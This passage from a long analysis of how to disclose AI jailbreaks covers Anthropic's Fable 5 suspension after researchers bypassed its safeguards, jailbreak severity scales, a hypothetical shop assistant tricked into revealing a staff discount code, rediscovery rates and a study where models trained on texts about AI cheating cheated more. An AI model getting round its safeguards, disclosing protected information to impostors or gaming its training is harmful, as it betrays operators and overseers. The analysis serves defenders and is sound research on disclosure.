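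Readers' intentions matter more, but an author can't check them or control who reads a public paper. Anthropic has a similar problem when it decides which cybersecurity requests its Claude Fable 5 model should answer. It sorts these requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful for both attack and defence. Penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its own systems, is in the high-risk group. It differs from a crime only in who does the work and who authorised it. Anthropic can't yet give access only to people it knows to be legitimate, so it tries to block the whole high-risk group.

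### Working inputs

A rule against printing working inputs is easier to apply, since anyone can run an input and see whether it works. But the result depends on the model and the date. Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark of more than 1,010 prompts, written by experts to test whether models would help with weapons, terrorism and crime, and Scale AI has published 500 of them. If one of those 500 gets past a single weak model, the rule would classify the benchmark as attack guidance, even though the same prompt is only a test question for models that refuse it.

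The rule also permits publications that contain no inputs but still help attackers. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, withheld his prompts but listed the model that writes them among the tools he was releasing.

Rankings are a milder case. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and gives the chance that one attempt will get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, two of its newest reports gave 5.7% for one company's model and 1.4% for another's. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average against the first model and 71 against the second, so he could use the figures to choose which to attack first.

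Figures that help customers choose a model also embarrass the company that did worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of an earlier version. Customers can't tell from this whether the model is secure by any common standard. FAR.AI therefore ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against a selection of models. Publishing such comparisons seems right because they help defenders so much, a benefit that a rule about working inputs leaves out.

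### Uplift to the reader

Uplift comes closest to measuring what people fear from a publication. Anthropic uses it to decide which software vulnerabilities Fable 5 may look for. The company tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix those that many models can already find.

However, authors who considered only the attacker's gain would have to withhold many ordinary security advisories. As Anthropic acknowledges, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or from the patch that fixes it. Security researchers have long accepted this risk because they believe defenders gain more, and the US government has taken the same view of most newly discovered flaws.

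Uplift can also change after publication. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak for one company's model while a rival's model answers the same requests without any jailbreak. Attackers can already get those answers, so she publishes her finding. Later, the rival adds a safeguard. Her jailbreak is now the easiest way to get the answers, and she can't undo its publication.

### Whether a fix exists

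Under coordinated disclosure, researchers often wait for a fix before they publish. Waiting makes less sense when nobody can fix the flaw completely. An employer with a vulnerable CV-scoring tool needs a warning now, and a researcher who waits for a complete fix might never give one.

A fix may also block one technique without removing the capability it exposed. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a filter to stop one way around Fable 5's safeguards, and says the filter blocks it in over 99% of cases. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains that the filter detects the reported prompt and reroutes it to an older model. Fable 5 itself still has the capability. A researcher following this test could have published the technique as soon as the filter was running, and a reader could then have regained access to that capability by finding a variation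 the filter missed.

It is much less clear how dangerous that capability was. Anthropic and the US government had spent most of June disagreeing about it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the best human experts, so it gave access only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work. It released Fable 5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, including classifiers that block dangerous requests.

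Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order required Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

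Anthropic disputed the decision the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the government's letter contained no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the report showed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had also received reports of other potential jailbreaks, which it dismissed as harmless responses or minor findings. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

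By the end of June, Anthropic had test results to support this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit demonstration did. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only let through requests in what it calls the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution.

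The government's reasons are harder to reconstruct. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with their concerns. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, evidently considered the bypass a real defect, since he wrote that he hoped Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release.

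Officials may also have worried about what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, since it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* mentions a claim that the US National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. If that is true, even a small gap in Fable's safeguards could look like a warning of something worse. Techzine still agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

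The dispute ended in stages. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that their negotiations had made "significant progress". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again that day and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, but he didn't say how severe the original finding had been.

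Anthropic's tests are the most specific evidence about severity, and they suggest that the bypass helped attackers little or not at all. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, while its main product was off the market. The tests also cover only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so they can't show what a skilled attacker might have found by using the same technique on other software. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's own testing body, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the government ordered the suspension, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

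Part of the disagreement may have come from whether people judged the exploit code by its type or by its uplift. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5 to refuse, so someone judging by type would take the code seriously, while someone judging by uplift would not, because much weaker models could write it. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

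The other tests would not have settled the matter. Amazon's researchers presumably meant to help. A fix for the reported technique became available between 12 and 30 June, but that didn't show how urgent it had been. A rule against printing working inputs would have barred Techzine from printing what was reportedly the prompt, three words that any programmer might type on an ordinary working day.

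### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic hopes the scale will let developers and governments discuss future findings in the same terms. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

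A jailbreak's level depends on four criteria, including capability gain and breadth. Capability gain, also called uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. This score is lower if only an expert can tell the model's good results from its useless ones, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on.

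The remaining criteria concern how soon a jailbreak could cause harm. Ease of weaponization measures the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, assuming the attacker already has the recipe. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get the recipe. A jailbreak that takes great skill with language models to use can still have a high capability gain, because capability gain depends on what the output offers to someone who knows about hacking.

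Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding makes sense if each score is roughly a logarithm, since

log(*abcd*) = log *a* + log *b* + log *c* + log *d*.

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests that adding the scores amounts to multiplying the underlying risks. On this reading, a jailbreak that is twice as useful and works on three times as many targets is six times as bad. But a score of zero on a logarithmic scale stands for a factor of one, so a useless jailbreak that was broad, easy and public could still get a high total. Anthropic avoids this with a separate rule that stops the scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero.

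Assessors can raise the initial level but not lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed one. Anthropic thus treats uplift as essential and the lack of a fix as an aggravating factor, and ignores the finder's intent.

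Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many companies' software uses to record events. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's first hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. In the second, a jailbroken model finds the same vulnerability today. Anthropic rates the first jailbreak as more severe and gives the second a zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

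A severity score therefore needs a date, as does the list of tools that the assessor compared the jailbreak with. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 bypass would probably score zero or close to it. The rule about capability gain is reasonable even if it favours Anthropic, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing does not make them more dangerous. A sceptic could object that Anthropic wrote a scale that gives little weight to an incident that embarrassed it, and first outlined that scale in the post announcing the end of the suspension.

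The result depends heavily on the capability-gain score, which is a problem if developers contest the severity of the findings they receive, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain. The ban on lowering a level prevents a developer from overruling the total, but a developer that first gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain never reaches the total. To check that zero, an outside researcher would need to see which other models and tools the developer had tried.

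### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to compare the severity of flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people need a standard way to discuss severity when a type of security problem will never be fully solved, and that the software industry took two decades to learn this.

The Frontier Model Forum has released the first version of a common standard for grading jailbreaks. Kumari reported in *Explained* in November 2026 that the Forum would test the standard on different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Tom's Hardware considers the standard "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic had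 helped write it.

The Forum scores each criterion from zero to three. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. It then combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. The table compares the ends of the two scales.

| Criterion | Anthropic: lowest and highest | Forum: lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools; output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools; roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
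| Breadth, or scope | A single vulnerability; many targets, tasks or types of attack | A single action or target; at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Skilled prompting and many retries; one prompt and one or two tries | Constant steering by an expert; an automated attack that a novice can start |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret; already public, or as easy to find as if it were | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; anyone can look it up |

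The Forum gives capability gain more influence than Anthropic's scale does. According to Tom's Hardware, this score acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. Presumably a jailbreak that adds little to existing tools can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use. On Anthropic's scale, high scores on the other three criteria could raise its rating.

The Forum also explains that developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, using their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. For example, a jailbroken model that can only knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic would score zero for capability gain, because criminals already sell such attacks. The website's owner would still want the developer to stop it. This clarification is useful after the Fable 5 dispute, because a government might accept a zero more readily if the developer still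 had to respond.

Neither scale has a criterion for what the jailbroken model is connected to. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks severity should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions. Either scale could give the same score to a jailbreak of a chatbot that can only write text and a jailbreak of an agent that can read customer records. The model's developer often doesn't know which of these its customers have built, so it may have to publish a score for the model and let each customer adjust it.

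### Rating a paper instead of a jailbreak

Both scales rate jailbreaks, but a paper may disclose a whole jailbreak, part of one, or only its existence. A reviewer who gave the paper the jailbreak's score would rate all three disclosures the same.

The reviewer could instead score the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if the paper were public. The difference would be the paper's contribution to the risk. Capability gain and breadth would usually stay the same, because they describe what the jailbreak does for someone who has it. Discoverability would change most. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public, as it would be if the paper printed the trigger. Releasing a tool that runs the attack along with the paper would also raise the score for ease of weaponization.

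Redacted papers are harder to score. Anthropic measures ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker has the recipe, but readers of a redacted paper have only some of it. The reviewer would have to estimate how much work reconstructing the rest would take, and who could do it. At level 4 the paper contains a method that produces many jailbreaks, so the reviewer would need to score the worst one readers could plausibly make with it, including jailbreaks of models that don't exist yet. A method that still works on the next generation of models could become more useful over time, unlike Log4Shell, which became less useful to a jailbreaker.

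Anthropic's discoverability rule also rewards researchers for publishing jailbreaks instead of reporting them privately. A jailbreak scores lower if the researcher reports it privately and keeps quiet than if she posts it online. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks, so her silence may make the fix less urgent. As Tom's Hardware describes the Forum's version, the lowest score depends on the cost and access needed to find the jailbreak, not on the finder's silence. This is better for private reporters, although publication would still raise the score. Anthropic could avoid the problem by basing its deadline for a fix on the score a jailbreak would have if it were public.

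The more basic gap is that neither scale measures the benefits of publishing. In the earlier inequality, a severity score helps estimate *L*, the harm of an attack, and part of *p*, the added risk from publishing, but not *q* or *S*, which represent the benefits. A reviewer who used only the score would therefore always prefer the paper that disclosed less.

The reviewer also could not use either scale for a paper on biological weapons without new criteria. Anthropic could test its claim about Fable 5 by giving eight other models the same task and reading the code they wrote. It is harder to check whether an answer about a pathogen goes beyond what a novice could already learn and carry out, because that may take laboratory work.

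Someone also has to review the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page says that all the Forum's material on AI and cyber threats goes through expert review before publication, because the material may create information hazards. An independent researcher has no such reviewers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could review the report, but the researcher would have to trust it with the full attack.

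### A discount code at five levels of detail

Reviewers could also consider each detail separately. For example, a garden shop might have a chat assistant that knows a staff discount code and should give it only to employees. The shop rents the assistant from a software company that supplies many other shops. A researcher who finds that the assistant can be fooled could describe the finding at any of the five levels of detail.

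| Level | The published finding | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence and frequency | "The assistant revealed a staff discount code in 22 of 100 test chats." | The shop knows it has a problem and can watch for unusual use of the code | A reason to try |
| 2. Mechanism | "The assistant believes customers who claim to be employees and never checks the staff records." | The shop can make its checkout accept the code only from staff accounts | The idea of posing as an employee, but not a claim that works |
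| 3. Conditions | "This happens in version 3 of the software when the customer has not logged in." | Other shops can tell whether they have the flaw, and can require a login until the software company fixes it | A way to choose which shops to try |
| 4. Method | "The assistant accepts any order number in the staff format, which appears on staff receipts." | The software company can generate hundreds of numbers to test its fix | New numbers whenever a shop blocks the old ones |
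| 5. Triggers and outputs | "A customer who typed order number ST-4471 received the code PLUM20." | The shop can repeat the failure in a minute and cancel the code | A discount, without even talking to the assistant |

The garden shop benefits most from level 2. Once its checkout verifies staff accounts, it no longer matters what customers type or whether the assistant accepts it. With level 1 alone, the shop would have to search its chat logs for the cause.

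Level 3 mainly helps the other shops. The researcher doesn't know who they are, so she can't warn them privately. Publishing the version number also helps attackers choose targets, but the shops can require a login the same day. She therefore has a good case for publishing levels 1 to 3, along with the advice to require a login, before the software company has a fix.

Only the software company and the garden shop need levels 4 and 5, and she can email both. Publishing those levels would add almost nothing to anyone's defence and would save attackers most of the work. Anthropic similarly prohibits some cybersecurity uses of Fable 5 outright because they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. In this example, she should publish levels 1 to 3 and withhold levels 4 and 5, at least until the fix arrives.

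After the fix, the most specific details may be the safest to publish. Once the shop cancels PLUM20, the code is worthless and the researcher can print it. The method at level 4 still works on every shop that hasn't updated from version 3, so she should hold it back for longer. Harmful outputs from other jailbreaks can't be cancelled. For example, usable instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

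Whether a report becomes attack guidance also depends on how easy the flaw is to exploit. In this example, a customer needs an order number in a particular format. If the assistant believed anyone who said he worked at the shop, the level 2 description would already tell an attacker what to do. In that case, the researcher should tell the shop before publishing and give it the afternoon it needs to change the checkout.

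## Whether withholding detail slows attackers

The advice to publish the first three levels of detail and withhold the last two assumes that someone who knows only the mechanism still needs a good deal of time to build a working attack. Researchers have measured parts of this delay for software flaws, but there is much less evidence for language models.

### What a delay is worth

Let *F* be the time an attacker needs after reading the full attack, *M* the time needed after reading only the mechanism, and *D* the time the developer needs to install a fix, all counted from the day of publication. Withholding the detail delays the attacker by *M* − *F*. It prevents the attack altogether only if

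*F* < *D* < *M*.

Suppose an attacker can copy a published jailbreak in an hour but needs three weeks to rebuild it from a description. If the developer installs a fix ten days after publication, an attacker working from the description finishes too late. If the fix takes 60 days, that attacker can use the jailbreak for 39 days instead of almost 60. If the developer fixed the flaw before publication, the detail matters only if some copies of the model haven't been updated or a small change gets the jailbreak past the fix.

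Withholding detail also reduces the number of people who can attack. For example, if 1,000 people would misuse a jailbreak they could copy, but only 20 of them could rebuild it themselves, withholding the details stops the other 980 until one of the 20 posts it online.

The fastest attacker's time is therefore the one that matters, and it can be far below the average. If the 20 attackers start together and work independently, and their times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three weeks, the first will finish after about one day on average (21 days divided by 20). This estimate is pessimistic because real attackers don't all start at once, and a criminal with a working jailbreak may keep it to himself.

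### Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe set out the conditions under which publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. The balance depends on whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, on their own or from others on their side, and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. It also depends on how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

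Ordinary software bugs tend to meet most of these conditions. Attackers may already know of the bug, the vendor can usually write a patch, and the internet makes the patch easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to meet them less well, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions instead of code. For example, nobody can send the public an update that makes them immune to a program that imitates a relative's voice on the telephone. Banks could change how they identify callers, but that would be slow and expensive.

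Jailbreaks fall between software bugs and cloned voices. A fix for a hosted model reaches every user at once, but it can't take back weapon instructions that the model has already written. Publication also brings less outside help than it does for open-source software, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model and can only suggest defences or test them on open-weight models.

Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions explain why the answer differs between fields, but they are not weighted. Two people could use the list and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks attackers already know most jailbreaks and the other thinks they know very few. Deciding between them requires knowing what attackers do before and after a disclosure.

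### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has yet made public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a study of such attacks that the two had presented in 2012. They used records from 11 million Windows computers running security software from Symantec, Bilge's employer. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched the computers' download histories for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before anyone had disclosed the flaw it exploited, they had found a zero-day attack.

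They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, these attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

Bilge and Dumitras also looked at flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, and found that 42% were first exploited within 30 days of it. A defender who needs two months to install a patch would be too late for many of them.

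This pattern suggests that secrecy kept the flaws from most attackers but not from the most capable ones. A researcher who withholds a jailbreak can hope for roughly the same result. The pattern also supports Schneier's warning that customers may trust a system that somebody is already attacking.

The figure of 100,000 needs some caution. Some of the increase may come from a change of measure, because for the period before disclosure the researchers counted downloads of files they identified later, and for the period after it they counted antivirus detections. Causation may also run the other way, with a flaw becoming public because attacks on it have started to spread and someone has noticed. The data covered only Symantec's customers, and the download records began in February 2008, so the researchers treat their durations as lower bounds.

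The study also does not separate the effect of announcing a flaw from the effect of publishing its details. Public databases recorded the release of an exploit for only 4 of the 18 flaws. Much of the later growth in attacks probably came from criminals reusing exploits that other attackers had already tested, as Bilge and Dumitras suggest. If so, leaving technical details out of the advisory would not have prevented that growth, because most of the harm would have depended on whether those exploits leaked from one group to another.

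Supporters of full disclosure accept that it increases attacks, but they expect the increase to make vendors patch faster. Arora and colleagues' study supports this expectation. According to Bilge and Dumitras, buyers of a new exploit sometimes pay in instalments, each due only if the vendor has still not released a patch, so attackers pay more the longer a patch takes.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

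Keeping a flaw secret achieves little if other people soon find it. Two teams tried to measure how often this happens in software. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of zero-day exploits and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports in the records of four software projects.

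| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200 exploits and the flaws they use, from 2002 to 2016 | 2,679 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, from 2009 to 2017 |
| What counts as a second find | Someone outside the group finds the flaw and makes it public | A different person or organisation reports the same flaw, usually before a patch is public |
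| Share found again | About 5.7% after a year | 12.7% overall |
| Variation | Less than 1% within 90 days | 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android |

Herr and colleagues first put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year, in a July 2017 version whose abstract appears in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). They lowered the figure in October after finding that some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same bug more than once.

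The two remaining estimates differ partly because they measure different things. People who collect exploits for attack have reason to prefer flaws that are hard for others to find. People who report bugs to Google or Mozilla often look in the same places, sometimes with the same tools. Neither team could count finds that stayed secret, including those by other states and criminals, which worry critics of government stockpiles. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised this objection to the RAND study, according to The Intercept (2017). Even without these finds, RAND's share reached 40% over the full 14 years.

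At these rates, an embargo of a few months on a software bug would usually have ended before anyone else reported the bug. Even for Android, nearly four flaws in five had no second report. This counts against the claim that attackers generally already know about the flaws, at least for serious software bugs before 2017.

Rediscovery rates are less reassuring for jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need the particular one a researcher has withheld. Any that works will do. If a model has 200 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, an attacker who finds one has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding the researcher's. The rediscovery rate would be tiny, but the attacker would still have a working jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence that jailbreaks are plentiful makes this a realistic problem. The time it takes to find any working jailbreak is a more useful measure.

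Herr and colleagues suggest that flaws found by several people may be easier to find, so a researcher deciding what to withhold can consider how hard a flaw was to discover. If she found a jailbreak in an afternoon with public techniques, others will probably find it or something similar soon, and withholding the details will do little to slow attackers. Withholding them may slow attackers considerably if the discovery took her team four months and special access.

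Ablon and Bogart also found that the median time to turn an exploitable flaw into a fully working exploit was 22 days. This is perhaps the nearest software equivalent to *M*, although the people writing the exploits were specialists who had usually studied the flaw in depth. Someone with only a short advisory would have needed longer, and most people could not have done it at all.

### The staged release of GPT-2

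OpenAI carried out an early test of withholding in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published a paper about the model and released a small version, but held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released the larger versions in stages over the following months, ending with the largest in November.

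Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the case of two Brown University students who built their own version of OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model. The students released it in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Their release ended OpenAI's delay for everyone, including people who could not have built a copy themselves.

Six months was still a substantial delay, and OpenAI and others could use it to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its text. It's hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very useful to propagandists. Without a similar model released all at once for comparison, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

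GPT-2 is also an imperfect guide to jailbreaks. OpenAI withheld a finished product, and nobody was working on a patch to make it safe to release. The students had to pay for or borrow a lot of computing power to train their copy, while someone rebuilding a jailbreak may need only an account and patience. Withholding a trigger today would probably delay attackers by less than six months.

### What AI has changed

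Ablon and Bogart measured 22 days of skilled human work, some of which language models can now do. Anthropic's tests suggested that even models weaker than Claude Fable 5 can write exploit code for a known flaw. If so, leaving that code out of a software advisory protects users less than it once did.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported an exposed server in November 2026. It held a set of tools called exploit_agent, which someone had built to research vulnerabilities and turn them into weapons. This is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't establish how often the tools worked or whether their owner started from public advisories.

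Automation reduces *M*, but its effect on the number of attackers may matter more. In the earlier example, withholding the trigger stopped 980 of 1,000 people because they lacked the skill to rebuild it. If a language model can supply that skill, many of the 980 can rebuild the trigger. The model's safeguards should make this harder, since the attacker would have to ask it for help with an attack. However, an attacker can use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

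*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that reproduced 30 published jailbreak attacks in an average of about 28 minutes each. For 8 of the attacks, the system used only the paper's text. The papers described their methods (level 4 on the scale of detail), so the result does not show that a level 2 account of the mechanism would have been enough.

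This experiment weakens the case for one common compromise, describing the method in full and withholding only the code. That may now delay an attacker by less than an hour. Withholding the method as well should delay attackers longer, but this experiment doesn't show how much longer. The same uncertainty applies to the poetry study, which withheld the poems but described their general form.

A developer could measure how much withholding detail delays attackers by timing three groups of testers. The first group would get a mechanism-level account of a jailbreak the developer has already fixed, the second would get the method, and the third would get only what is already public. All three would attack an old copy of the model on a closed server, with the same AI tools. If the first group took about as long as the third, the mechanism would have been safe to publish. If the first group took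 about as long as the second, withholding the method would have achieved almost nothing. The developer could publish the times without publishing any of the attacks.

Defenders also get faster. A developer can use its own models to write variations of a reported jailbreak, test a new filter and look for mistakes. Withholding detail still helps if *D* falls as quickly as *M*. This is plausible for a hosted chatbot but much less likely for a hospital that must test every software update before installing it.

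### Shorter deadlines for software bugs

Two organisations that report many software bugs have decided that secrecy no longer lasts as long as it did. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give vendors 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws found by its Claude models before it makes the flaws public. The new deadline applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and less severe ones get 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

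Anthropic's reasons, as Infosecurity Magazine reports them, concern both sides of the race. The old deadlines assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says "neither assumption holds today", because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The duplicate reports that Linux maintainers receive on the same day are consistent with this. If Herr and colleagues repeated their count on bug reports from 2026, they would probably get a much higher figure than 12.7%.

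Maintainers may not be able to keep up. When Anthropic announced the change, some of the serious bugs it had reported were already past the 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. If some maintainers can't fix a bug in three months, a one-month deadline may expose their users without producing a patch any sooner. Anthropic accepts that the change could put more pressure on maintainers. It says it will send guidance with each report, provide a patch or temporary fix where it can, and agree on separate timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

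Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether deadlines should depend on a bug's severity. Project Zero sets one deadline for all bugs because, it argues, attackers are no more likely to find a severe bug than a minor one. That may be true, but a severe bug does more damage each day it stays unfixed, and Anthropic's separate deadlines account for this.

Anthropic still plans to wait after a patch becomes available before it publishes the full technical account, but for 30 days, down from 45. During that time, customers can learn that they need the patch and install it, while attackers have to work out the flaw from the patch and the notice. Withholding detail is most useful in this situation because defenders know exactly what to do with the time. But the shorter wait also suggests that Anthropic expects attackers to work out flaws sooner than before.

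Some companies have moved to fixed deadlines, but OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to strict timelines. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before it publishes, with exceptions if attackers are already using the flaw or if the vendor doesn't respond or act. It expects the policy to change substantially as AI automates more security research.

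None of these policies covers jailbreaks that outsiders report to the companies. Anthropic will publish another company's serious bug after 30 days, while its biological bounty sets no date after which participants may publish. Incomplete fixes justify part of the difference, but the point about rediscovery applies to jailbreaks too. Attackers can build automated systems like the one government testers used against Anthropic's safeguards, and a permanent secrecy agreement protects less as jailbreaks become easier for software to find.

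### Published analyses as training data

Developers train language models on public text, which may include research on how earlier models failed. A later model trained on a published analysis might learn an attack method and explain it to a user who would never have found the paper, or it might learn to behave as the paper describes.

Withholding triggers and methods reduces the first risk because a model can't repeat unpublished details, though it may work them out for itself. The second risk does not depend on triggers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed an AI system's tendency to cheat on its training tasks but gave no examples of it. The models became somewhat more likely to cheat. Standard further training removed the most serious effects but left some traces.

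A real paper would have a much weaker effect, because the researchers used a large set of documents that all made the same point. One analysis among billions of web pages is unlikely to change a model noticeably. The concern is more reasonable when thousands of papers, news articles and forum posts describe a subject in similar terms, but redacting a single paper would do little to reduce their combined effect.

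Developers can deal with the problem better than authors can, because they choose the training data and can leave documents out. An author can help by including a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and exclude the document. Human readers can still use the whole analysis. The string doesn't work if developers ignore it or if someone copies the text to another site without it.

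## Whether outsiders can check an analysis with parts removed

Removing triggers and methods from a paper keeps them from attackers, but it also removes evidence. If a researcher reports that a model failed in 40 of 100 trials and withholds the prompts, her readers have to decide whether to believe her. They can check part of her work if she publishes everything else needed for a replication.

### What a replication needs

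To repeat the test, another researcher needs the inputs, the model version, the number of trials and the rule for counting a success.

| Item | Why it matters | What the author can safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A small change of wording can change the failure rate | Their number, origin and type of harm; the inputs themselves can go to reviewers |
| Model version and settings | Developers change hosted models, and some settings make answers more random | Usually everything, once the developer has had time to respond |
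| Number of trials | A few trials leave a wide margin of error, and repeated attempts raise the success rate | Everything, including the number of attempts per request |
| Success rule | A loose rule counts useless answers as successes | The rule, but not always the answers that illustrate it |

A second researcher who lacks the withheld inputs could write new ones from the published description of the mechanism. If the model fails on the new inputs about as often as on the originals, the result supports the mechanism better than an exact repeat would, because it doesn't depend on the original wording. If the model rarely fails, the new inputs may be weaker than the originals.

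A success rate is easy to misread without the number of attempts behind it, which is easy to publish. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. An author who makes ten independent attempts per request, and counts the request as a success if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't compare them with other results unless they know how many attempts the author made per request.

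### Why reported success rates mislead

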